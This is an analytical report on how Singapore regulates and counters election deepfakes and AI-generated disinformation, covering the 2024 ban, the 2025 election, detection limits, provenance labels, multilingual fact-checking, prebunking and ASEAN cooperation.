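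This approach restricts satire most. Teo told members that most memes and satire would be safe because a reasonable person can recognise a caricature. But a lifelike satirical video of a candidate could still be banned, even with a prominent label, if some viewers might believe it. A lower threshold for realism protects more of the viewers who are easily deceived, but it also forbids more satire. Teo defended the low threshold by arguing that no group of voters, however small, should vote on the basis of a false depiction.

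The prime minister, who leads one of the competing parties, appoints the Returning Officer, who decides whether to issue orders. Teo replied that the same rules and dates apply to every candidate, that the government would tell the public about any orders, and that people who thought an order was wrong could appeal to the officer and then ask a court for judicial review. These are real safeguards, as is the need for a candidate's declaration, but a court is unlikely to restore a video in time to affect an election that lasts less than three weeks.

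One supporter of the Bill objected to its exemption for authorised news agencies, arguing that readers who skim headlines and pictures might mistake a fake in a news report for real, and that the exemption gave established outlets a freedom that others lacked. Teo said news organisations need to show fakes in order to warn people about them, much as they do with scams. That is a good reason to allow such reporting, but it doesn't explain why an unlicensed fact-checker should have less freedom to do it.

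### The 2025 general election

The ban's first test was the general election of 3 May 2025, which the government called on 15 April. CNA found 73 AI-made videos related to the election on TikTok in the first five days after the announcement, compared with 64 between 14 March and 14 April, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). The rate rose from about two a day to nearly fifteen. Some videos showed politicians in football kit, imperial court robes or a Wonder Woman costume.

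Eleven of the 73 videos contained digitally made or altered images of prospective candidates and might therefore have broken the law. Including videos that combined genuine footage with AI avatars or voices brings the number to 27. These are CNA's assessments, not official findings. The most widely viewed of the 11 had more than 70,000 plays and used an AI portrait of Wong with a voiceover in Thai. Its caption correctly said that parliament had been dissolved, so the video may not have been election advertising.

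The deepfake that caused most concern in those first days showed Halimah Yacob, a former president, appearing to criticise the government. She reported it to the police. International IDEA describes the video as a violation of the 2024 rules, but the ban did not apply because Halimah was not a candidate. During the debate, two members had asked Teo to cover fakes of other influential people. Teo declined because she saw no workable way to decide who was influential enough. That is a reasonable objection to a general rule, but it would not have been difficult to decide that a former head of state was influential enough.

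Fake accounts were far more numerous than deepfakes. In an analysis summarised by International IDEA, CNA found that more than 900 fake Facebook accounts posted over 5,000 comments within a day of the government's announcement of foreign interference in the election. CNA's *GE2025* (2025) reported that a later check found more than 1,600 suspected fake accounts and 8,000 comments over two days. MDDI was also looking into accounts that attacked candidates and often used fake AI images, according to Mothership's *Authorities investigating social media accounts targeting political parties during GE2025* (2025).

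The deepfake ban does not cover written comments from an invented person, because they do not depict a candidate. MDDI (2025) told Parliament in September that it had made no removal requests over fake accounts. It had worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, which acted against accounts that broke its rules. This supports Ang's point that the law needs help from platforms.

The authorities ordered Meta to block several Facebook posts, including posts by two Malaysian politicians and an Australian citizen who had given up Singapore citizenship, according to the *Joint MHA-ELD Statement on Takedown of Foreign Online Election Advertising* (2025). The posts broke a separate ban on election advertising by foreigners, and none was a deepfake. The government had presented the 2024 Act mainly as protection against deepfakes, but the Act also extended the Returning Officer's powers to the ban on foreign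 advertising, which allowed the authorities to use it against ordinary text.

Neither that statement nor Teo's July review of the election mentions an order against a deepfake of a candidate. The government had promised to announce such orders, so there were probably few or none. Teo said Singapore had not seen a surge in "egregious misinformation or malicious synthetic content", and that most AI material was entertainment, such as memes, parody and light-hearted voiceovers. She also said laws alone were not enough, much as Ang had in 2024. Teo had sponsored the law and gave no figures, but her description fits the costumes and avatars that CNA found.

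### Explaining the quiet

Voters' own accounts are consistent with an election that had fairly little AI-manipulated content. Soon, Pang and Quek (2026) surveyed 2,071 eligible voters online between 5 and 20 May 2025 for *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025*, an Institute of Policy Studies working paper. They set quotas for age, gender and race to match the population. During the election, 64.3 per cent of respondents said they had rarely or never come across AI-manipulated content, and 35.8 per cent said they had at least sometimes. The question did not separate playful content, such as a prime minister in fancy dress, from deceptive content, such as a fake confession.

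People can report only the fakes they noticed. Of the respondents, 53.4 per cent were confident that they could recognise AI-manipulated content, but a survey by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which Teo cited, found that only one in four people could tell deepfakes from genuine videos. Soon and colleagues suggest that there may have been little abuse, the new law may have deterred people, or respondents may have failed to recognise what they saw. They do not choose between these explanations, and their survey data cannot show which is correct.

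Deterrence is one plausible explanation. MDDI's *Joint Advisory on Online Conduct During General Election* warned the public about the new offence, and a Singaporean with a traceable account had good reason to take the warning seriously. Other explanations are just as plausible. The PAP won 87 of 97 seats with 65.6 per cent of the vote, and a forger has less to gain from a contest that one party dominates. POFMA was also already in force, and the authorities were watching the platforms. A researcher would need a similar election without the ban to isolate its effect, and Singapore has not had one since generative AI became cheap to use.

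Canada offers a rough comparison. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* examined 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Most of the deepfakes it detected were harmless or unrelated to politics, and the harmful ones received only 0.12 per cent of all views. Highly realistic images were less common but attracted more engagement. The study measured the reach of deepfakes but not how people voted, and its sample did not include TikTok, where CNA found all 73 of the Singapore videos.

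That omission could matter a good deal, because a low average is compatible with an occasional fake that reaches millions. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) cites a Radio-Canada report that a fake video of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew more than three million views in one day. Some commenters on TikTok did not seem to suspect that it was fake.

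Teo and He both used Slovakia's 2023 election to argue for the ban. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, a pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. It spread during a period when the media could not discuss election news, and Šimečka lost after leading in the polls. Teo said nobody could be certain whether the recording contributed to his defeat. According to He, political scientists generally concluded that the deepfake alone did not cause it. The recording was also popular on Telegram channels that favoured Šimečka's opponent, Robert Fico, where many listeners presumably had no intention of voting for Šimečka.

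## Detection, labelling and the other defences Ang discusses

Before the Returning Officer can order a platform to remove a deepfake, officials have to show that it is one. On 6 September 2024, three days before the government tabled the election bill, Ang and Faizal wrote for RSIS that the available tools were "still insufficient" for detecting deepfakes made with generative AI. They gave no figures. Most of the defences Ang has proposed, alone or with Faizal, could help even if nobody could prove that a video was synthetic.

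### Spotting synthetic media

A deepfake detector is usually a neural network trained on genuine and fake recordings. It scores each new clip, and someone has to choose the score above which to call a clip fake. Other tools work by comparison. Teo told Parliament that AlchemiX, developed by a Singapore government science agency, compares a suspected deepfake with a recording of the speaker's real voice. That should work better for a prime minister with years of recorded speeches than for a first-time candidate.

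Detectors tend to do badly on fakes unlike those in their training data. In 2021, Hao Li showed a defence conference in Singapore a fake speech by Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil. Li said the previous year's best detectors had found no manipulation in any frame of it, according to *Deep dive into deepfakes*.

Chandra and colleagues ran a much larger test for *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025). They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 for audio and 45 for images, which can leave a detector little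 better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

These results support Ang and Faizal's judgement for the year they made it. Forgers and detector makers have both improved their methods since then. Yang Yinping, director of the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS), called detection a "cat-and-mouse game", according to Marketing-Interactive. The Singapore government set up CATOS to develop detection tools.

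Even a good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose an election office checks 1,000 clips, 20 of them fake, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine clips. The detector flags 18 fakes and 49 genuine clips, so nearly three in four of its alarms are false.

Singapore's election ban allows for this uncertainty. Detection tools give "a certain confidence level, but it is not 100 per cent", according to an explanation of the bill quoted in The New Paper's *Bill to combat digitally manipulated content tabled*. Officials therefore give a lot of weight to the candidate's own declaration.

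People outside the government cannot easily judge its detection tools. When He Ting Ru asked in August 2024 how accurate they were, MDDI (2024) replied that it does not publish accuracy levels because it constantly updates the tools and because malicious actors might exploit the information. The risk of exploitation is a good reason not to disclose how a detector works. But a forger would learn very little from an overall error rate, and publishing it would help a candidate or a judge decide how far to trust a finding.

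Most voters have no detector and must rely on their own judgement. Koh (2025), in *3 out of 4 in Singapore cannot identify deepfake content*, reports that most respondents to the Cyber Security Agency's 2024 survey were confident they could spot deepfakes, but only one in four could. This overconfidence may be the bigger problem, because people who trust their own eyes have little reason to check. Yang advises people to stop looking for unnatural blinking or a blurred mouth, since newer fakes may show neither.

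Some impersonations use no AI, so deepfake detectors cannot catch them. In April 2021, politicians from Britain and the Baltic states said a deepfake had fooled them on video calls with a man posing as an aide to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The pranksters behind the calls said they had used only make-up and careful camera angles. If so, even a perfect detector would have found no AI, and the politicians might have taken that result as proof that the caller was genuine.

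### Flagging misleading stories

In his 2026 commentary, Ang proposes that Singapore use multilingual language models developed in Asia to flag sensational rhetoric in languages other than English as it appears, before it goes viral.

A deepfake detector examines images and sound to estimate whether a machine made them. A language model would read the captions or a transcript and estimate whether the story was sensational or misleading, however the video was made. Each could catch cases that the other would miss. The posts about Indians in Singapore used pictures of real streets and a real festival, so a deepfake detector would probably have passed them, while a language model might have flagged the accompanying text. A language model could miss the fake 2024 videos of Lee Hsien Loong, because a calm statement about the South China Sea contains nothing sensational to flag.

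Sensational stories can be true, so a model needs reliable, current information about the cabinet to judge whether it is really in "turmoil". Fluency in Mandarin does not provide that information. Ang observes that global platforms often lack the local expertise to tell legitimate political discussion from coordinated deception. A model trained on more Asian text should interpret slang and cultural references better, but it could still mistake an angry citizen for a propagandist. Ang does not name a model or cite a test of one on this task. An obvious candidate would be SEA-LION, a family of Southeast Asian language models developed by AI Singapore, where he is co-chief data officer.

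The proposal is most convincing as a way to decide what human monitors should look at first. A false alarm would then take up a few minutes of a fact-checker's time. If a platform automatically hid whatever the model flagged, it would mistakenly hide some people's legitimate complaints about the government.

### Labels and the promised code

In their July 2024 RSIS commentary, Ang and Faizal reported that Teo was considering a labelling scheme for AI tools and content, but they did not say whether they thought it would work. Ang does not assess labels in the September 2024 or March 2026 commentaries either. His remark in the 2021 CNA article was about how states use deepfakes. These sources therefore do not show whether he supports or opposes labelling.

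A provenance label can be a visible mark, such as "made with AI", or a record embedded in the file. The software that makes or edits a picture creates the embedded record by logging what it did and adding a digital signature. Anyone with a suitable tool can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the file without recording the change. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main standard for such records. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in July that the coalition has more than 6,000 members, including the major AI companies, and that the Singapore government is in contact with it.

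CATOS has developed a tool of this kind, Provo, that lets news publishers and others embed labels in images and videos. Anyone can read the labels with a free browser extension, according to Koh (2025) in *Free tool to counter deepfake content to launch in 2026*. Marketing-Interactive reports that the labels survive reposting but disappear if an unauthorised person manipulates the image.

Such labels are more useful for confirming genuine footage than for exposing fakes. If the Prime Minister's Office labelled all its videos, a foreign official who did not know Lee's voice could check whether a clip about the South China Sea had come from the office. That would address Ang and Faizal's main worry about the 2024 videos. Politicians would also find it harder to dismiss a labelled recording as a deepfake. But the official would have to know that the office labelled everything, and a voter's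 phone video of a candidate would probably have no label.

Labels on AI-generated content are easier to defeat. A forger can choose software that adds no mark, crop out a visible one, or record the screen, which creates a new file without the embedded record. Labels also describe how a video was made, which is a poor guide to whether its claims are true. A label would appear on an accurate report with a synthetic narrator but not on a false rumour told by a real person.

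The label may also have less effect than its designers hope, even when people see it. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg and colleagues tested several kinds of label on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. All the labels reduced belief in the posts' claims, but those that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether participants said they would engage with the posts.

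Labelling only some fakes can make the unlabelled ones more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. Participants who saw the warnings rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than did participants who saw no warnings. The study tested fact-checkers' warnings rather than AI labels, but viewers who are used to AI labels could also come to trust unlabelled fakes more.

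Platforms can press creators to disclose their use of AI. Instagram is restricting the reach of those who don't, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Instagram to limit reach of unlabelled AI-generated content*. But enforcing the rule still depends on detection, because Instagram has to recognise AI content that nobody has labelled.

Singapore planned to give platforms wider duties. When MDDI announced the election bill in September 2024, it said the Infocomm Media Development Authority would write a code of practice requiring specified social media services to prevent and counter the abuse of digitally manipulated content. A ministry spokesperson told Mothership (2024) that the code would set "ground rules" for platforms after the election. Teo told Parliament that the companies had been receptive and that the government aimed to introduce the code in 2025.

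The government has not announced issuing or dropping the code. In August 2026, a member of parliament asked about mandatory labels like those in the European Union's AI Act. MDDI (2026) answered that it was still monitoring foreign rules and technical standards and would assess whether to require labels. It mentioned two existing online safety codes, which cover harmful content including AI-generated material, but did not mention the code promised in 2024.

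The government has meanwhile introduced two other measures that partly address the same problems. Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Social Media Services* (2026), in force since 31 July, requires designated platforms to disrupt malicious accounts and activities quickly. An Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June to help victims of online harm, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026). Its first phase covers five harms, including harassment and image abuse, and deepfake abuse will be added later, according to Connected to India's *Online harm victims given new legal protection in Singapore*. Neither measure regulates manipulated political content in general, and the misleading but legal videos that worry Ang may fall outside both.

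### Corrections in the wrong language

Ang's most original argument is that corrections may not reach people who use other languages. He says experts in Singapore monitor falsehoods mainly in English and so miss early signs of a campaign in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil. He cites research in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, which found that most monitoring and debunking worldwide is in the languages of rich Western countries. In Singapore's 2020 census, slightly more than half of residents spoke a language other than English most often at home. Use of these languages varies with age, education, income and immigration status, so a gap in fact-checking could leave whole social groups with a different version of events.

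Even when someone identifies a false video, the correction may fail in two ways. A viewer who saw an exciting video in Mandarin may never see a factual press release in English. If the viewer does see the correction, the video's makers can call it "government suppression" and claim that an English-speaking elite is hiding a truth that only Mandarin speakers dare to hear.

The evidence is stronger for the problem of reach than for the problem of suppression. Most respondents to Ang and Zhang's survey believed the official clarifications they saw, so reaching people with a correction may be harder than persuading them. Ang gives no example of a Singapore audience that rejected a correction because it was in English.

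He may also understate what the non-English media already do. Lianhe Zaobao reported on the Chinese-language videos before he did, and many people who speak Mandarin at home also read English. The gap is probably widest among people who get their news from YouTube or private chats and don't follow a newspaper in any language, and a translated press release would help them only a little.

Professional monitoring has grown since Ang wrote. CNA Verify, a newsroom unit that investigates disinformation operations, particularly those aimed at Singapore, marked its first year in November, according to CNA (2026). CNA's investigations have covered Chinese-language material, which addresses part of Ang's complaint about monitoring, but the problem of reach remains if the findings circulate mainly among people who read English.

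### Trusted speakers and early warnings

Ang proposes relying on influencers and community figures who are fluent in these languages and already trusted in their own circles. They would correct a falsehood in the language and on the platform where it started, such as WhatsApp, WeChat or Telegram. They would also explain the motives and tactics behind such videos before people see them, an approach researchers call "prebunking".

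Carey and colleagues tested something close to both ideas in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025). In survey experiments in the United States and Brazil, they gave some participants advance warnings about false claims of election fraud and facts about election security. Others read statements from people who affirmed the results despite having a possible political interest in disputing them. Both approaches increased confidence in elections.

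The second result suggests that Singapore would need speakers who often criticise the government. They would be more convincing when saying that a story about a cabinet split was invented, whereas a community leader who always defends the government may add little to an official denial. Critics may not want to join an official programme, and joining one could make them less independent and therefore less persuasive. Ang does not say who would choose the speakers, pay them or check their facts.

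His proposed warnings also differ from those in the experiment because they would teach people about general tactics rather than one false claim. Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this approach on YouTube for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), using short advertisements about techniques such as emotionally manipulative language. In a one-question test within about a day, people who had seen the advertisements were roughly five percentage points better than others at recognising a technique. The gain was small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply. The YouTube test did not measure whether viewers later shared fewer falsehoods.

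Singapore has already tried a version of prebunking. Before the 2025 election, the Ministry of Home Affairs ran a campaign showing how influence operations in other countries had used deepfakes and AI-generated posts, according to MDDI. The National Library Board also teaches people to check sources through its S.U.R.E. programme. In July 2026, Neo Kok Beng, a nominated member of parliament, asked whether Singapore's laws were too reactive. Hamzah reports that Goh Pei Ming mentioned the option of "going upstream" and called a discerning population the most important defence. Ang would presumably agree, but he also wants speakers who are active in particular chat groups, in the right language, soon after a false story appears.

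### Cooperation in Southeast Asia

The proposals for regional cooperation come from the two commentaries Ang wrote with Faizal in 2024. They draw on the example of Ukraine, which defended its computer networks with help from US Cyber Command, Microsoft and independent security researchers. Ang and Faizal stress that Ukraine built these relationships over many years, and conclude that Southeast Asian defence ministries should start building theirs before a crisis. The comparison is stronger for cyberattacks than for propaganda, because Microsoft can help a ministry remove an intruder from its network but has much less power over what people believe after watching a video on another company's platform.

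Ang and Faizal's preferred channel is the ASEAN defence ministers' Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE), which opened in Singapore in 2023. It runs a Malware Information Sharing Platform, a system for exchanging technical details of attacks, such as the web addresses an attacker uses. It also co-organises an annual Digital Defence Symposium, where officials can meet technology companies and counterparts from outside the region. Ang and Faizal want the ministries to use the platform and the symposium to deal with AI-powered influence operations.

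Some evidence about influence operations would suit such a platform. For example, if Singapore shared the IP address and web-traffic account that Leong and Ang found behind Asianews.io, officials in Jakarta or Manila could search for the same operator's other sites without needing any secret information.

Ang and Faizal acknowledge that secrecy is a serious obstacle to sharing information about threats, because defence ministries often guard it closely. They argue that the growing use of AI in conflicts makes sharing worthwhile, but they do not explain how to overcome the ministries' reluctance. Civilian bodies may find sharing easier, because OpenAI, newspapers and university researchers published much of the evidence about the operations Ang discusses. Two civilian centres, one run with Japan and one in Singapore, already work with industry on cybersecurity.

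Technology companies also sell defences directly. In March 2025, before its midterm elections, the Philippine government announced a deepfake task force and a detection tool from Ensign, a Singapore-based company. The government had compared four tools and bought 500 licences for 2 million pesos, according to Manila Bulletin's *Gov't launches anti-deepfake task force, AI tool* (2025). That is a modest 4,000 pesos per licence, but the price is not evidence of the tool's accuracy. ASEAN governments could benefit from pooling their results from such trials.

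Ang and Faizal also discuss non-aggression pacts in cyberspace, modelled on a 2015 agreement between China and Russia. Each side would promise not to attack the other, and regular talks between their cyber defenders would make it harder for a third party to trick one into blaming the other. They doubt that Southeast Asia could reach such pacts, because ASEAN is not an alliance and its members are neither leading cyber powers nor major powers with a history of rivalry.

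The first of these reasons is weak, because states do not need an alliance to promise not to attack each other. ASEAN's founding members renounced the use of force against each other in a 1976 treaty. A better objection is that a pact among neighbours would not bind the people behind most of the known cases, such as Iranian operators and anonymous video makers. The regular talks would still be useful without a pact, since an official in Manila who knew a counterpart in another capital could call to ask about a suspicious recording.

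Recent cases give the region's governments more reason to talk. The false story about a secret meeting with Singapore's ambassador to Indonesia, which CNA examined in November 2026, involved two ASEAN members. A joint denial would probably have been more convincing than one from Singapore alone. In Malaysia, complaints about deepfakes rose from 917 in 2024 to 3,612 in 2025, and reached 7,967 in the first five and a half months of 2026, according to The Star's *Teo* (2026). Part of the increase may be because people are more willing to report deepfakes, and the figures do not separate political fakes from scams, but Singapore's police have no such count. If ASEAN members agreed on what to count, they could at least see whether the same fakes were spreading between countries.
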